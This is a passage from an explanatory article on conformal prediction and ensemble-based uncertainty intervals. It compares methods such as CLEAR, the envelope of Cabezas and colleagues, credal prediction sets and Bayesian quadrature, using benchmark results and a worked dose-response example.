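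On seventeen datasets with a 95% coverage target, calibrated intervals from the ensemble alone were on average 17.4% wider than *CLEAR*'s, and those from an improved form of conformalized quantile regression were 28.2% wider. The most informative comparison is with quantile regression fitted to the ensemble's errors. Its intervals were only 3% wider than *CLEAR*'s, although their quantile loss was 9.4% higher. Most of the reduction in width over quantile regression therefore came from modelling the errors instead of the outcomes, and much less came from adding the ensemble's disagreement.

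In a test on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the ensemble part was 0.03 times as large as the noise part when the model used two features per house. With all of the roughly eighty features, it was 7.7 times as large, and the average 90% interval narrowed from about $98,600 to $56,700. More features explain more of the price but also give the model more to estimate.

Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, keep the components visible in a different way. They draw many models from a posterior and calculate each model's 90% interval for the new case. They then discard the most extreme endpoints, take the range that covers the remaining intervals, and widen or narrow it by a calibrated constant.

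In the dose example, each line's own interval is ±6.6 mmHg. If the doctor discards the lowest 5% of lower endpoints and the highest 5% of upper ones, the differences between the lines add 1.5 to A's margin and 7.5 to B's. If calibration then subtracts 1.5 from everyone's margin, A gets about ±6.5 and B about ±12.6. The doctor can see that more than half of B's margin comes from not knowing the line.

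The method again guarantees average coverage, and its conditional coverage approaches the target as the data grow if the model is correct. Cabezas and colleagues tested their method on twelve datasets in the 2026 comparison mentioned above. A version that discards fewer endpoints where training data are sparse had the best score, or tied for it, on nine. On concrete-strength data, its intervals were 1.15 times as wide for outliers as for ordinary cases, while those from conformalized quantile regression were 0.83 times as wide. On power-station data, however, it scored 17.7, worse than the 15.3 of conformalized quantile regression.

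On the same power-station data, the method improved the score from 39.2 to 34.1 in the EPICSCORE experiments, but in the tests by Cabezas and colleagues, the ordinary intervals already scored 15.30 and EPICSCORE scored 15.29. Much of the first improvement may therefore have come from compensating for a weak quantile model.

### Prediction sets from several classifiers

For classification, *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) starts from a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions over the labels. An ensemble can supply one, made up of its members' predictions and all their weighted averages. The researchers then look for the smallest prediction set that has 90% coverage under every distribution in the credal set.

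Suppose one classifier gives a skin lesion a 95% probability of being a mole and 5% of being melanoma, and another gives 60% and 40%. "Mole" alone reaches 90% coverage under the first classifier but not the second. The optimal rule always includes "mole" and includes "melanoma" with probability 0.75, because 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9. Including a diagnosis at random is odd in medical practice, but it makes coverage exactly 90% under the second classifier and keeps the average set as small as possible. If the doctor averaged the two classifiers first, the rule would include melanoma with probability 0.56, and coverage would be only 82% if the second classifier were right.

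If the true distribution is always in the credal set, these Bernoulli prediction sets have conditional coverage for every case. That condition is usually impossible to check, so Javanmardi and colleagues also calibrate the required coverage level on cases whose true label probabilities are known approximately, for example from many annotators. This guarantees at least a 90% chance that conditional coverage reaches 90% for a new case. The guarantee is stronger than average coverage, but it requires much richer calibration data, and conditional coverage can still fall below 90% in up to a tenth of cases.

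Without calibration, sets from an ensemble reached 90% conditional coverage for 52% of small photographs, 61% of sentence pairs and 33% of medical scans. Calibration raised these figures to between 90% and 94%. The scans had only two possible labels, and the average calibrated set contained 1.93 of them, so the sets were hardly informative. When the researchers calibrated with a single label per case, as most hospitals would have to, the figure for photographs did not improve.

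### Conformal prediction as Bayesian inference

In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025), Jake Snell and Thomas Griffiths interpret the conformal calculation as Bayesian quadrature, which estimates an integral from a limited number of points. Here the integral is the average loss over the whole population, such as the share of outcomes an interval misses, and the points are the calibration cases.

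As Wu and colleagues explain the method, the analyst sorts the n calibration losses and adds one more, equal to the largest loss possible. The unknown average loss is then at most, in a probabilistic sense,

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + U₂ℓ₂ + … + Uₙ₊₁ℓₙ₊₁

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ₊₁ are the sorted losses and the U's are random weights that sum to 1, with every such combination equally likely.

For the doctor's margin of ±6.9, the loss is 0 for the eighteen calibration patients inside the margin and 1 for the patient outside it. The added loss is also 1, so L⁺ is the sum of two of the twenty random weights. Its mean is 2/20, or 10%, which is the usual conformal guarantee, but L⁺ has a 42% chance of exceeding 10%.

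Earlier, 42% was the share of imagined calibration sets that would give coverage below 90%. In the Bayesian reading, it is a cautious probability that the margin the doctor has actually calculated covers fewer than 90% of patients. If the doctor instead uses the largest calibration error, ±8.4, as the margin, they can be about 86% sure of 90% coverage. To be 90% sure, they would need at least 22 calibration patients.

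The 42% is useful alongside the 90%, but it contains less information about these nineteen patients than it may seem to. Only the number of misses enters the calculation, so any nineteen patients would give the same 42%, even nineteen with unusually small errors. It also concerns the miss rate among all the clinic's patients, so B learns nothing from it about dose 15.

### One guarantee, many intervals

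Deliu and Liseo see calibration and Bayesian modelling as complementary, and they don't claim to end the dispute between the two schools. *Uncertainty Quantification-Incorporated Ensemble Model for Personalized Prediction of Severe Radiotherapy-Induced Immunosuppression* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing its intervals as "personalized, mathematically guaranteed", but that guarantee also holds only on average over patients.

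The dose example shows how much freedom this leaves. The table gives the margins in mmHg for six scores. It then gives the coverage at dose 15 in two cases: if the relation is linear, and if the effect levels off at dose 10 and no earlier patient took more than that. In the third, fifth and sixth rows, a typical patient's margin is ±7.1 mmHg.

| Score | Patient A | Patient B | Coverage at dose 15, linear | Coverage at dose 15, levels off |
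|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | ±6.9 | ±6.9 | 74% | 30% |
| Error divided by predictive deviation | ±7.0 | ±10.3 | 91% | 52% |
| Posterior density | ±7.0 | ±8.9 | 86% | 43% |
| Error divided by ensemble spread | ±5.4 | ±27.4 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| *CLEAR*, equal multipliers | ±6.6 | ±11.6 | 94% | 60% |
| Envelope of Cabezas and colleagues | ±6.5 | ±12.6 | 96% | 66% |

When the score is fixed in advance, every row has the same guarantee of 90% average coverage, but B's margin varies by a factor of four across the rows. None of the nineteen calibration patients took a dose like hers, so their data can't show which row is right for her. If the effect levels off, the crude division by ensemble spread happens to protect her best.

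The choice of prior has the same effect. If the doctor's prior for the slope carries as much weight as the twenty records, B's predictive deviation falls from 6.1 to 5.2 and her interval narrows to about ±8.8, whether or not the prior is accurate. A's interval stays the same, and the calibration errors hardly change.

The conditional coverage theorems for EPICSCORE, *CLEAR* and the method of Cabezas and colleagues don't show that the disagreement between models is the right size when data are scarce, either. They describe what happens as the data grow and the fitted models converge to the truth, by which point the models no longer disagree. The benchmarks are only a little more informative, because they split each dataset at random, so most test cases resemble the training cases.

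Treating five patients at dose 15 would give the doctor more information. Their average fall would have a standard error of about 1.8 mmHg, small enough to distinguish the 32 mmHg that the line predicts from the 22 mmHg expected if the effect levels off.
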